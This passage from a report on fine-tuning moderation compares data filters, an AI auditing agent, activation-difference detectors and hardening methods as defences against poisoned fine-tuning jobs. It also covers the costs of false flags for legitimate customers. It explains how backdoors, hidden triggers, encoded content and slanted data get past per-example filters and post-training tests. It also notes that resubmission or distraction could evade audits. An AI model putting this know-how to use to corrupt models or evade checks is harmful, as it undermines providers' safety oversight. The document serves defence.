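A strict limit for every model would reject more clean files from customers of resistant models, which do not need that protection. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 clean files of 5,000 examples each, including 1,000 for a very susceptible model. With the 74% filter from the earlier example, a limit of 58 flags for every model would reject about 1,400 of these files. Applying that limit only to the susceptible model and keeping a limit of 70 for the others would reject about 180.

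If the same provider used the best filter in the table, with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a limit of 12 flags for all models would reject only about 50 clean files and catch 91% of files with ten harmful examples. Relaxing the limit for resistant models would spare very few clean files, so the case for different limits depends on the classifier being mediocre. As classifiers improve, a single strict limit rejects few enough clean files to be used for every model the provider sells.

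A provider can also apply a uniform standard to the tuned model instead of the data. If every tuned model has to pass the same safety test, more jobs will fail on a susceptible model, because the same data does more damage to it. The test therefore works like a stricter data limit for that model, and the provider doesn't have to measure its susceptibility. OpenAI and Microsoft already run such tests, although neither company presents them as a response to susceptibility.

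Such a test can substitute for calibration only if it is reliable, and OpenAI's was not especially reliable in 2024. Bowen and colleagues tuned GPT-4o twice on datasets of only book passages, as controls for two of their experiments. One model passed and the other failed. The politically biased versions of GPT-4o also all passed, while the same test blocked GPT-4o mini. This perplexed the researchers, who had expected OpenAI to check the more capable model at least as strictly.

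Even a reliable test of a tuned model would miss behaviour that appears only in response to a secret phrase, as in Qi and colleagues' experiment, and the provider can run the test only after paying for the training. Data limits are therefore still useful. A sensible arrangement would hold all tuned models of similar capability to one safety standard and set each model's data limit low enough that most files that pass it produce a model that meets the standard.

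### Has anyone tried it?

No provider or researcher appears to have published a test of calibrated moderation. A test would have to measure how susceptible several models are, set a different limit for each, and compare the resulting harm and false rejections with those under a single limit.

Egler and colleagues audited models fine-tuned from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and wrote that a provider could adjust the rejection threshold to its own requirements. But their published detection rates combine results across the models, so they do not show whether a different threshold for each would have worked better.

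OpenAI has moderated fine-tuning differently for different models, adding checks as it released newer ones. Bowen and colleagues saw no special checks on fine-tuning for GPT-3.5, which became available for tuning in August 2023. OpenAI added data screening with GPT-4 that November, and a test of the tuned model with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o in the summer of 2024. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, two customers found that OpenAI rejected their data for GPT-4o mini after similar jobs had run on GPT-3.5. Neither report shows that OpenAI had measured the models' susceptibility.

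OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning does not mention different pass thresholds for different models. When OpenAI links strictness to particular models, it does so because of their capabilities. According to its page on safety checks for requests, the enforcement criteria may change with new model releases, and the company connects its biological and chemical restrictions to AI's growing capabilities in biology. Like Microsoft, OpenAI has publicly explained why models that could do more damage should get stricter checks, but neither company has published a rationale for stricter checks on models that are easier to corrupt.

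## What do checks on single examples miss, and can checking the whole job catch it?

A filter that checks examples one at a time can pass a dataset that corrupts the model, because the harm may come from the examples' combined effect. Making the filter stricter doesn't help if no single example looks harmful. Checking the whole job, meaning the dataset and the tuned model together, catches some of these cases. In the most direct test of this approach, an AI agent detected a little over half of the harmful jobs, all of which existing defences had missed.

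### Why a lower threshold doesn't help

A filter scores each example's text separately, but the text may not reveal how training on that example would change the model. Training also adds up the examples' gradients, so hundreds of innocuous examples can each push the parameters slightly towards compliance with harmful requests and together produce a large change.

In the extreme case, the examples in a harmful dataset get the same spread of scores as ordinary ones. Then, for any threshold τ,

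$$\text{recall} = P(\text{score} \ge \tau \mid \text{harmful}) = P(\text{score} \ge \tau \mid \text{harmless}) = \text{false-positive rate}$$

If the provider lowers the threshold until the filter flags 10% of harmless examples, the filter also flags 10% of harmful ones. Deleting the flagged examples then leaves the poisoning rate unchanged, and rejecting files with too many flags rejects harmless and harmful files equally often.

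Some real datasets are close to this extreme. Egler and colleagues ran eight harmful datasets through OpenAI's public moderation tool, and it flagged nothing in most of them. Two had more flags only because the researchers built them from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which the tool flags 10.75% of examples. One mixed ten examples designed to weaken refusals into 990 from HelpSteer, and the tool flagged none of the ten. Deleting everything it flagged would have removed about 106 harmless examples and raised the poisoning rate from 1% to about 1.1%.

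Several kinds of data cause this problem, and some of them involve no attacker.

| Kind of data | Why a filter may pass each example |
|---|---|
| Training in general obedience | The requests and answers are harmless in themselves |
| Encoded content | The harmful meaning does not appear in plain text |
| Behaviour tied to a hidden trigger | Each example can look like ordinary work |
| Narrowly flawed work, such as insecure code | The flaws look like ordinary mistakes |
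| A slanted selection | Each item is a legitimate opinion |
| Output from a misaligned model | The text may have nothing to do with the trait it passes on |
| Harmful content inside ordinary examples | Most of each example is harmless |
| Ordinary data that happens to weaken refusals | There is nothing harmful to find |

A better classifier would help with some of these. When harmful content sits inside ordinary examples, the classifier can still see the harmful text, although *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that embedding it this way can substantially reduce how often guardrail models detect it. For encoded content, *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's moderation tool with a Claude model told to look for hidden messages. In seven tests, the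 moderation tool never caught more than 0.2% of the encoded harmful requests, while Claude caught between 46% and 100%, depending on the encoding. But no classifier of single examples can find a slant that exists only in the balance of the whole dataset.

### What testing the tuned model adds

A post-training evaluation can catch damage from data that looked innocent and from harmful data that the filter missed. In Bowen and colleagues' experiments, the data screen let almost every poisoned dataset through, but OpenAI's evaluation then disabled the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini trained on openly harmful data. The researchers found this partly reassuring, but also took it as a sign that both models can learn harmful behaviour from a small amount of data.

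The evaluation can only detect misbehaviour that its requests bring out. OpenAI's 13 categories include none for ordinary political slant, and its evaluation passed the versions of GPT-4o that had become strongly biased. Hidden triggers are even harder to detect. If a model misbehaves only when a request contains a certain phrase, a test without that phrase will miss the problem, even with more requests of the same kind or a stricter pass mark.

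Egler and colleagues saw this when they tested their harmful models. Many looked fairly safe when given the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had used in 2023. They gave many more harmful answers once the researchers adapted the requests to what each dataset taught, for instance by adding the trigger or using the encoding.

An outsider would have to guess how to adapt the requests, but a provider can look for clues in the dataset and then prompt the model to test any suspicion.

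### An agent that audits the job

Egler and colleagues gave this task to an AI agent, a language model that works in steps and chooses which tools to use. They used Claude Sonnet 4 with written instructions but no special training. The agent could open training examples one at a time, read a smaller model's summary of the whole dataset, ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question, and write and run code. It could also run the 330 harmful requests, either in their standard form or adapted to a pattern it had found in the data. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explained its evidence.

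The researchers tuned 13 models for the test through OpenAI's API. Eight were harmful:

- two that complied with harmful requests under a particular system prompt
- two trained on encoded content
- one trained on insecure code, and one on insecure code with a trigger
- one trained on number sequences from a misaligned model
- one trained on the HelpSteer mixture with its ten harmful examples

The five harmless models were trained on Alpaca, HelpSteer, protein data, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, so each set was used in 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones.

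The table shows the share of harmful audits the agent detected at thresholds that allowed false-positive rates of 0%, 1% and 5%.

| Tools | 0% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Dataset and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Dataset, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
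| Dataset, questions, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Dataset, questions, adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Dataset, questions, adapted benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All tools, including code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the agent detected 23.1% of the harmful audits from the data alone and 19.4% from the standard benchmark alone. With all the tools, it detected 56.2%, or 90 of the 160.

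The adapted benchmark gives the clearest reason to check the dataset and the model together. Detection at a 0% false-positive rate rose from 1.9% with the standard requests to 45.3% when the agent could adapt them. In some audits of models trained on encoded content, the agent worked out the encoding from the training examples and used it to ask for something harmful. The tuned model complied, while the original model could not understand the request.

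A summary of the whole dataset helped the agent detect the job that hid ten harmful examples among 990 others. An agent that opened 20 of those 1,000 examples at random would have only about an 18% chance of seeing any of the ten. The agent had the most trouble with the number sequences, which contained almost nothing suspicious.

### How much weight can the 56% bear?

The study shows that an agent can find harmful jobs that existing checks miss, but the exact detection rate is uncertain. The 1% false-positive rate rests on one wrong verdict in 100 audits of harmless models. Even if those audits were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from almost 0% to about 5%. But they covered only five models, so they were not independent, and one more harmless model that the agent flagged could change the result considerably.

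The results in the table are unstable. On the adapted benchmark, detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 47.7% to 4.2% when the researchers added the summary, then rose to 56.2% when they let the agent run code. At a 5% false-positive rate, detection with the same three sets of tools ranged only from 57.6% to 60.1%. The agent's ability to spot harmful jobs probably changed little, and the swings came from a few harmless audits with very high scores. If even one harmless audit scores 10, any threshold that excludes it also excludes every harmful job.

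Giving the agent all the tools did not make it better overall. AUROC compares detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful job scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The agent scored 0.849 with only the dataset and 0.811 with all the tools. It scored highest, 0.865, with the dataset, questions and the adapted benchmark. Compared with the full set, that smaller set also let the agent flag harmful jobs in far more audits at a 0% false-positive rate, but in fewer at 1% and 5%.

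Some of the false alarms were partly correct. The model tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests, although not very helpfully, and training on Alpaca is known to weaken refusals. The researchers had labelled these jobs harmless because their data was ordinary. A provider that wants to catch malicious customers would count such a flag as a mistake, while one that wants to release only safe models might count it as a success. Other flags were plainly wrong. The agent gave the protein job high scores because it mistook the data for false medical information. The researchers also note that a capable auditor can sometimes prompt a harmless model into giving a harmful answer, which makes the model look worse than it is.

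The 56.2% is an average over eight harmful jobs that the researchers chose, so it doesn't predict how often a provider would catch real attackers. Scores also varied between audits of the same job. If each audit had a 56.2% chance of catching a particular job, a customer who submitted that job three times would have about an 82% chance of getting it through at least once, unless the provider acted on the first detection.

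Combining several audits made the verdicts more reliable. The researchers had a second agent review the findings of ten separate audits, investigate further and give a final score. When the agents had only the dataset and questions to work with, this raised the detection rate from 5.6% to 49.4% at a 0% false-positive rate. A single audit with those tools cost about $1, while the average tuning job in the study cost $120. Ten audits and a review would cost somewhat more than $10, which is affordable for a $120 job but not for one that costs a few dollars.

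Detection also depends on which model does the auditing. With the same two tools and a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3% of harmful audits and OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6%. Qwen 2.5 72B raised fewer false alarms but could not draw out the harmful behaviour. All three models are now old, so a current one might do considerably better, but an attacker could also use a stronger model. The researchers tried to distract their auditor with irrelevant data and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

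### Looking inside the model

Egler and colleagues expected detection to improve if the agent could also examine a model's activations. A closed-model provider can do this because it has both the original model and the fine-tuned one.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes an agent that received the differences between the two models' activations. It identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of the test models, far more often than agents that could only question the models. But these models were trained on narrow subjects. More realistic training on a single field left weaker traces, and training on varied conversations left few or none. The method would therefore reveal little about a customer whose data covered many subjects.

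*CANARY* uses activation differences to produce an alarm. It runs 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts through both models and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It then removes the features linked to writing style and measures the size of what remains:

$$S(x) = \lVert \widehat{\Delta h}(x) \rVert^2$$

Here Δh is the difference in activations on prompt x, and the hat marks the filtered version. A provider would compare the average score with scores from models tuned on clean data.

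With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the AUROC was 1.000 when only 1% of the training data was harmful medical advice, well below the 7.5% at which harmful answers first appeared. Harmless changes of style caused no false alarms. This would be a large improvement on the auditing agent, but the evidence is limited. According to the abstract, the result holds for four models, but the comparison between models used data that was 5% or 10% harmful, and the AUROC for one model was only about 0.82. The largest of the four had 2 billion parameters.

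The method also did worse, at 0.82 to 0.86, when training changed only a small adapter. *CANARY* treats the use of a small adapter as an attacker's attempt to avoid detection. But any Google Cloud customer can choose the adapter's size, so a provider might encounter this weakness in ordinary jobs.

Hidden triggers need a different approach, because ordinary prompts do not set off the hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trained a trusted public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learned the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The two models therefore differed most on prompts related to the trigger, even those that did not contain it.

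The researchers then ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed. The method scored between 0.40 and 0.85 for eight models with hidden triggers, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scored 0.17 to 0.31. The researchers had added by hand a few groups related to the triggers, which probably made the search easier than it would be for a provider that didn't know what to look for. Somebody also has to interpret the ranked list, so it could guide an audit but would not by itself pass or fail a job.

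### Comparing the two models' outputs

A provider can also compare the two models without looking inside them. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, looked for models that insert planted content, such as a particular name, whenever they perform a certain task. Their method first measures how differently the two models predict the next token on each of 141 tasks:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{\text{tuned}} + p_{\text{base}})$$

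Each p is a model's set of probabilities for the next token, m is their average, and D_KL is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. D is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. Harmless tuning also changes these probabilities, so a large difference alone does not show that a model is corrupted. For the three tasks with the largest differences, the method searches the tuned model's answers for wording that appears in at least 60% of them but never in the original model's answers.

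Sun and colleagues tested this on 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on 1,000 harmless examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The attack worked in 53 of them, meaning the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers to the target task. The method flagged 45 of those 53 and identified the right task. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

These results depend on having the right task on the list. When the researchers removed it, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. A provider could reduce this problem by building the list from the customer's dataset, which Sun and colleagues' auditor could not see. But the method has a narrower purpose than the auditing agent. It could easily miss a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests, because such a model need not repeat any particular phrase.

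### Has detection improved since the auditing agent?

The newer methods look better on their own tests, but each study used different models and looked for different kinds of harm, so their results cannot be compared directly with the agent's 56.2%. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools more broadly, on 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. Tools that query the model from outside worked best overall, provided the agent had structured help in using them. Tools that examine the model's internals helped with some models, but their raw output was too long and noisy for an agent to use directly. This may explain why extra tools sometimes made Egler and colleagues' agent perform worse. *AuditBench* warns that testing on models made in only one way can create false confidence, and this caution applies to most of the results above.

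People find this work difficult too. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes auditing competitions in which some teams failed to uncover a model's hidden aims even after tens of hours.

A provider would be unwise to rely on any one check. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested defences designed for use before, during or after training, and found that a defence for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

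Activations can also help after release, when a customer uses a trigger or encoding that the audit missed. Youstra and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations from several tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B to recognise harmful requests. It identified 96.8% to 100% of encoded harmful requests, including some in a kind of encoding that was not in its training data. It generalised poorly when trained only on plain text, but much better when the training data included even one kind of encoding. The researchers did not test it against attackers who knew about it and tried to avoid it.

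## What does stricter moderation cost legitimate customers?

Stricter moderation turns away more customers whose data is harmless, including some who are building safety tools. Malicious jobs are probably rare, so even an accurate check may flag many more honest customers than dishonest ones. How much this hurts those honest customers depends on whether the provider deletes a few examples, refuses the whole job or has a person review it.

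### Who gets blocked

Most of what outsiders know about wrongly blocked jobs comes from posts on OpenAI's and Microsoft's forums. These posts show what kinds of work get blocked, but not how common the problem is, because customers whose jobs succeed have little reason to post.

A model needs examples of violence or hatred to learn to recognise them, but moderation can block those examples from its training data. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a training job that failed because Azure's check found 70 violent lines that the classifier needed. Microsoft had already allowed Ayala's organisation to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but that permission did not cover the checks on training data.

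In a classifier's training data, the harmful text is usually in the user's message and the target answer is only a label such as "violent", so this data mainly teaches the model to produce labels. A filter that checked each answer in the context of its request, instead of flagging harmful text anywhere in the example, would probably avoid rejecting many of these files.

Moderation can also block legitimate work on political speech. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic wanted to fine-tune GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse, but OpenAI refused the data, which contained some crude language. The academic then tried SemEval 2018, a benchmark for detecting which side a tweet takes, and OpenAI refused that too. Because anyone can obtain and inspect the benchmark, this report is easier to check than most. Another customer in the thread had the same problem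 with election campaign emails.

Developers of health tools work with training data that describes distress, and moderation can block it. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, the developer of a therapy assistant said that OpenAI blocked the training data even though ChatGPT responded well to the same prompts. In *Mental health training data warning*, a research student wrote that a file of 800 examples had failed. The student wanted a model to identify the causes of mental health problems from users' posts, so it had to learn from the troubling language in them. A support moderator on Microsoft's forum, replying to a customer (Müller, 2025), accepted that Azure's moderation can treat clinical phrases such as "suicidal thoughts denied" as unsafe. That exchange was not specifically about fine-tuning, but a hospital's training data would contain many such phrases.

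Some of the other refusals are harder to explain. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, thomas11 wrote that OpenAI had flagged a $500 job for harassment, although the data taught a specialised programming language and contained no negative words. A healthcare developer complained in *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization* that OpenAI had flagged names and search results.

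OpenAI's support service told thomas11 that there was no charge because the job had failed, and Microsoft doesn't charge for failed checks either. Customers mostly lose time and end up with worse data. One customer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* cut a dataset from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it, leaving five more than the minimum for a job. If someone building a classifier deletes the most violent examples, the model will probably perform worst on the content that is most important to catch.

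### How accurate is the moderation model?

OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer examples, which gives a rough false-positive rate for one ordinary dataset. One of the flagged examples that Egler and colleagues reproduce is a musing on why people fear death. But nobody has published a review of every flagged example, and some of the flags may be correct.

The tool's accuracy varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports it as AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the curve plots one against the other:

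$$\text{AUPRC} = \int_0^1 \text{precision}(R)\, dR$$

Here R stands for recall. Suppose a test contains ten items, two of them harmful, and the tool ranks the harmful ones first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the threshold that catches only the first harmful item and 2/4 at the threshold that catches both. The average of the two, 0.75, is a common estimate of the area. A perfect ranking scores 1, and in a large test a random ranking scores about the same as the share of items that are harmful.

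| Category | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 |
| Violence | 0.875 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 |
| Harassment | 0.832 |
| Hate | 0.790 |
| Advice on illicit acts | 0.747 |
| Hate with threats | 0.711 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.673 |
| Harassment with threats | 0.637 |

The tool performs worse on narrower categories. It separates sexual content from other text quite well, but it is much less reliable at separating threats from other harassment, or instructions for self-harm from discussion of it. Someone building a threat detector or a crisis-support tool depends on those distinctions.

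Part of the difference may come from the test, because AUPRC tends to be lower when harmful items are rarer, and OpenAI does not give the share for each category. The scores also date from September 2024 and cover only public data. OpenAI's screen for training files seems to differ from the public tool, so checking a file with the public tool is a poor way to predict whether it will pass. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer found that the tool flagged almost nothing in a file that OpenAI refused, while Egler and colleagues were able to tune GPT-4o on HelpSteer despite all the tool's flags.

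Azure customers have the same problem. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) used OpenAI's moderation tool to clean a dataset that included film and television dialogue, but Azure still rejected the dataset for violence.

OpenAI also warns that its moderation models may be biased against certain demographic groups, which would make errors fall more heavily on those groups. To reduce this bias, it trained the models on pairs of near-identical insults, one aimed at a group of people and the other at an object such as a blanket. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier model's AUPRC for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

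Automated moderation is still unreliable on slurs that a community has reclaimed. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general-purpose language models, four systems built for moderation, and Perspective API, an older moderation tool from Google's parent company. None reliably agreed with annotators from the communities concerned, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that Perspective API over-flags speech from LGBTQIA+ communities and speech that argues against hate. These studies examined ordinary content moderation rather than fine-tuning data, but a company that fine-tunes a model on conversations from such a community could expect more false flags than one that fine-tunes on invoices.

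### How many flags are right?

Even a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms when harmful jobs are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are harmful, and its check has a recall of 56% and a false-positive rate of 1%, close to the auditing agent's results. The numbers of jobs are illustrative, since outsiders do not know how many real jobs are harmful. If p is the harmful share, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

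$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.56}{0.001 \times 0.56 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 5.3\%$$

The check catches about 6 of the 10 harmful jobs and wrongly flags about 100 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 19 is correct. That share depends heavily on how many jobs are harmful.

| Harmful jobs in 10,000 | Harmful jobs caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
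|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 100 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 560 | 90 | 86% |

A stricter check can wrongly flag many more legitimate customers while catching few additional harmful jobs. If 10 of 10,000 jobs are harmful, raising the auditing agent's false-positive rate from 1% to 5% would wrongly flag another 400 customers and catch fewer than 0.5 more harmful jobs on average.

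A provider might also count a flag as correct when a job weakens a model's safety by accident. Such jobs are probably much more common than malicious ones, so more of the flags would be correct. But these customers need help with their data, and treating them as attackers would still be a mistake.

### Deleting examples or rejecting the job

OpenAI and Microsoft reject a whole fine-tuning job when its text data fails moderation. For images, OpenAI's policy was to exclude images of people, faces, children and CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out bots) and train on the rest, according to a reply to Lin (2025) in *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*.

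If a provider deletes flagged examples instead of rejecting the whole dataset, an occasional mistake does little harm. One customer estimated that OpenAI had wrongly excluded about 100 of 22,000 images, or 0.5%, and didn't consider it a serious problem. But wguo6358, in *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, put the figure at almost 80% for a set of pictures from industrial sites. At that rate, deletion ruins a dataset just as rejection does, and a customer who doesn't notice may pay to train a model on what remains.

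wguo6358 later realised that some of the pictures contained people's faces by accident. OpenAI's rules did exclude those, so at least some of the supposed false positives were correct. The error message didn't help, because it used the same wording for a policy violation as for an image that the system had failed to download.

For text, a reasonable compromise would be that if only a few examples are flagged, the provider deletes them and tells the customer how many, and if many are flagged, it stops the job for review. Customers training classifiers would still need an exception, since the deleted examples may be the most important ones for training.

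### What to tell a refused customer

A list of the failed examples would help both honest and malicious customers. In the thread about images, someone who appeared to work for OpenAI said the company had kept its error messages "intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse". The same person promised clearer reasons, but said OpenAI could not identify excluded examples unless they were serious enough to block the entire file.

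Vague rejection messages don't stop a determined attacker from experimenting. Several customers in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* described finding an acceptable file by trial and error, and an attacker would be at least as patient. Limiting how often a customer can resubmit a rejected file would address this more directly than hiding the reason for rejection from everyone.

Providers have intermediate options. Azure's message to Ayala gave the category and the number of lines, enough to tell a few stray examples from a problem with the whole dataset. The person from OpenAI went further for wguo6358, looking up the job and listing the positions of a dozen images to check. A provider could make it a rule to give every customer a general reason, and to give exact examples once a reviewer has found the customer's purpose credible.

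### Review, appeals and trusted customers

If only one flag in 19 is right, a provider should investigate a flagged job before refusing it. OpenAI suggests that companies using its moderation tool in their own products filter flagged content, send it for review, or take action against the account. Its guide to supervised fine-tuning doesn't mention human review of a failed job.

The cost of review is probably not the main obstacle. In the example, the provider would review about 106 flagged jobs. If each took half an hour and a reviewer cost $50 an hour, the total would be about $2,600, or 26 cents for each of the 10,000 jobs. With a false-positive rate of 5%, review would cost about $1.26 per job, which is about 1% of the $120 that Egler and colleagues' tuning jobs cost on average.

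Human review is harder to reconcile with privacy. Microsoft keeps only the verdict from its evaluation, so a reviewer would need the customer's permission to see the data. Reviewers would also miss some attacks, since a person who reads a few examples is unlikely to recognise an encoding or a hidden trigger. Automated auditing could help reviewers find these attacks.

Customers who believe a refusal was wrong have had little success getting it reversed. The developer of the therapy assistant could find no appeal process. Support staff advised the political researcher to remove the offending posts, which would have made the new model impossible to compare with the earlier one. According to another message in the thread, two OpenAI teams had not replied after a month. By contrast, in *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, OpenAI tells users of its Playground, a page for trying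 out models, to report wrongly flagged text by clicking a thumbs-down icon. A similar button for failed jobs would also let OpenAI see where its filter errs, but only in the cases customers report.

Some customers get looser rules in advance. The apparent OpenAI employee said that customers at a high enough "trust tier" could tune models on images of people. The base-rate calculation partly justifies this. If 1% of unknown customers' jobs are harmful but only 0.01% of verified customers' jobs are, about 36% of the jobs that the same check flags would be harmful among unknown customers, compared with 0.6% among verified ones. It would then be defensible to automatically refuse flagged jobs from unknown customers and send those from verified customers to a reviewer.

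Verification confirms who the customer is, but a verified hospital or university can still upload contaminated data. The data screen should therefore be more lenient for verified customers, but their tuned models should have to pass the same safety test as everyone else's. If verification depends on past spending, a large company will qualify easily, while a research student with 800 examples may not.

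### When the standard changes

Changes to a provider's checks also disrupt customers' work. The customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* had an unchanged dataset suddenly fail. They learned of OpenAI's corrective update only after posting, and might still have had to wait a day or two before retrying the job. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer complained that they had prepared a dataset carefully and OpenAI blocked it a month later. A provider could catch some of these errors by keeping a set of harmless jobs that have passed before and rerunning them whenever it changes a check.

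Replacing an old model can have the same effect. OpenAI recommends replacing tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4 with GPT-5.5, and GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-5.4 nano, but its supervised fine-tuning guide lists none of the three replacements as tunable. A customer can use the recommended model without tuning, tune GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini while still eligible, or move to another provider with different checks.

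A dataset that OpenAI accepted for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 may fail moderation when a customer reuses it to fine-tune a newer model. Customers who delete examples so that the dataset passes can no longer tell whether a change in performance comes from the model or from the missing data. They also have limited time to resolve this, because OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and an unanswered appeal can use up a month of that.

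Matching moderation to each model's susceptibility would make such surprises more common, because the limit would change with every new model. Providers could reduce the disruption by letting existing customers screen an old dataset against a new model's limit before they switch. They would have to restrict how often anyone could do this, because the service would help attackers just as much.

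## Can providers reduce the harm that gets through moderation?

A provider can make the model harder to corrupt, so that the harmful examples a filter misses do less damage. Several methods work in tests on small open-weight models, but some lose much of their effect when training lasts longer or changes all the parameters.

Such a defence flattens the dose-response curve, so the model tolerates more harmful data. In the earlier example, raising the tolerated share from 0.2% to 2% cut the recall the filter needed from 98% to 82%. A defence with that effect would let the provider raise the flagging threshold and wrongly flag fewer legitimate customers.

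### Hardening the model before release

A provider can give a model extra safety training before offering it for tuning. The usual approach is to simulate an attack by training a copy on harmful answers, then adjust the original so that the same change would do less damage. The provider does this once per model, so it takes less computation than a defence that runs in every job. But the protection is fixed in advance, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that it may fail when a job uses more updates or a higher learning rate than the developer prepared for.

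*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a method called PATCHER that simulates a longer attack. It trains a copy of the model on harmful data for many steps and records the total change in the parameters, δ. It then trains the original to give safe answers both with and without that change:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

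Here L_safe is low when the model gives safe answers, and α sets the balance between the two conditions. Reusing the same δ for many updates reduces computation.

The researchers hardened Qwen2.5-1.5B in several ways and then trained all its parameters on harmful answers. With ordinary safety training, the model still gave harmful answers to 56.0% of requests in one benchmark. Three earlier hardening methods did no better, at 57.4% (Booster), 72.6% (Vaccine) and 91.2% (TAR). PATCHER reduced the rate to 18.2%. It helped much less against a different harmful dataset, where the rate was 71.4%, compared with 76.1% for ordinary safety training.

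Booster did much better in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, where it cut harmful answers from 23.9% to 9.1%. They trained only a small adapter, and hardening may protect better against this than against training all the model's parameters. The two studies also used different models and data, so a provider would have to test hardening with its own training procedure.

### Constraining the training run

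The provider can also change how it trains on the customer's data. Zhang and colleagues tested four such methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 100 harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the tuned model answered.

| Method | What the provider does | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Trains as usual | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| SafeTune | Mixes safety examples into the customer's data | 25.4% | 36.3% | 64.7% |
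| Lisa | Alternates between the customer's data and safety data | 12.0% | 26.5% | 55.8% |
| BackdoorAlign | Teaches refusals with a secret phrase, then adds the phrase to users' prompts | 10.0% | 15.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepAlign | Trains refusals several tokens deep | 4.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% |

All four helped, but each became less effective as training went on. A provider that used one of them would also need to cap the number of passes over the training data, which would lower some customers' accuracy on their own task.

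Providers using these methods also have to balance the safety examples against the customer's examples, and the best balance depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found a fairly wide range of acceptable settings for code but only a narrow one for mathematics. A default that suits one customer could therefore leave another with a less safe model or a less useful one.

Their own method, safety-preserving fine-tuning, removes the part of each update that works against safety. Let g be the update that the customer's data calls for, and s a direction of length 1 that preserves safety. If g·s is negative, the two conflict, and in the simplest case the provider would apply

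$$g' = g - (g \cdot s)\,s$$

The new update has no component along s, so to a first approximation it teaches the customer's task without changing the model's safety. Zhang and colleagues report that the method recovers nearly all of a model's original safety, even when the customer's data is harmful. They also report that a single safety example is enough to estimate the main direction.

*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) targets attention heads, the components that determine how strongly each token influences the others. Heads often concentrate on one token, usually the first, called an attention sink. Surgery measures this concentration in each head for harmful answers and for refusals. During training, it penalises any head where the concentration is stronger for harmful answers.

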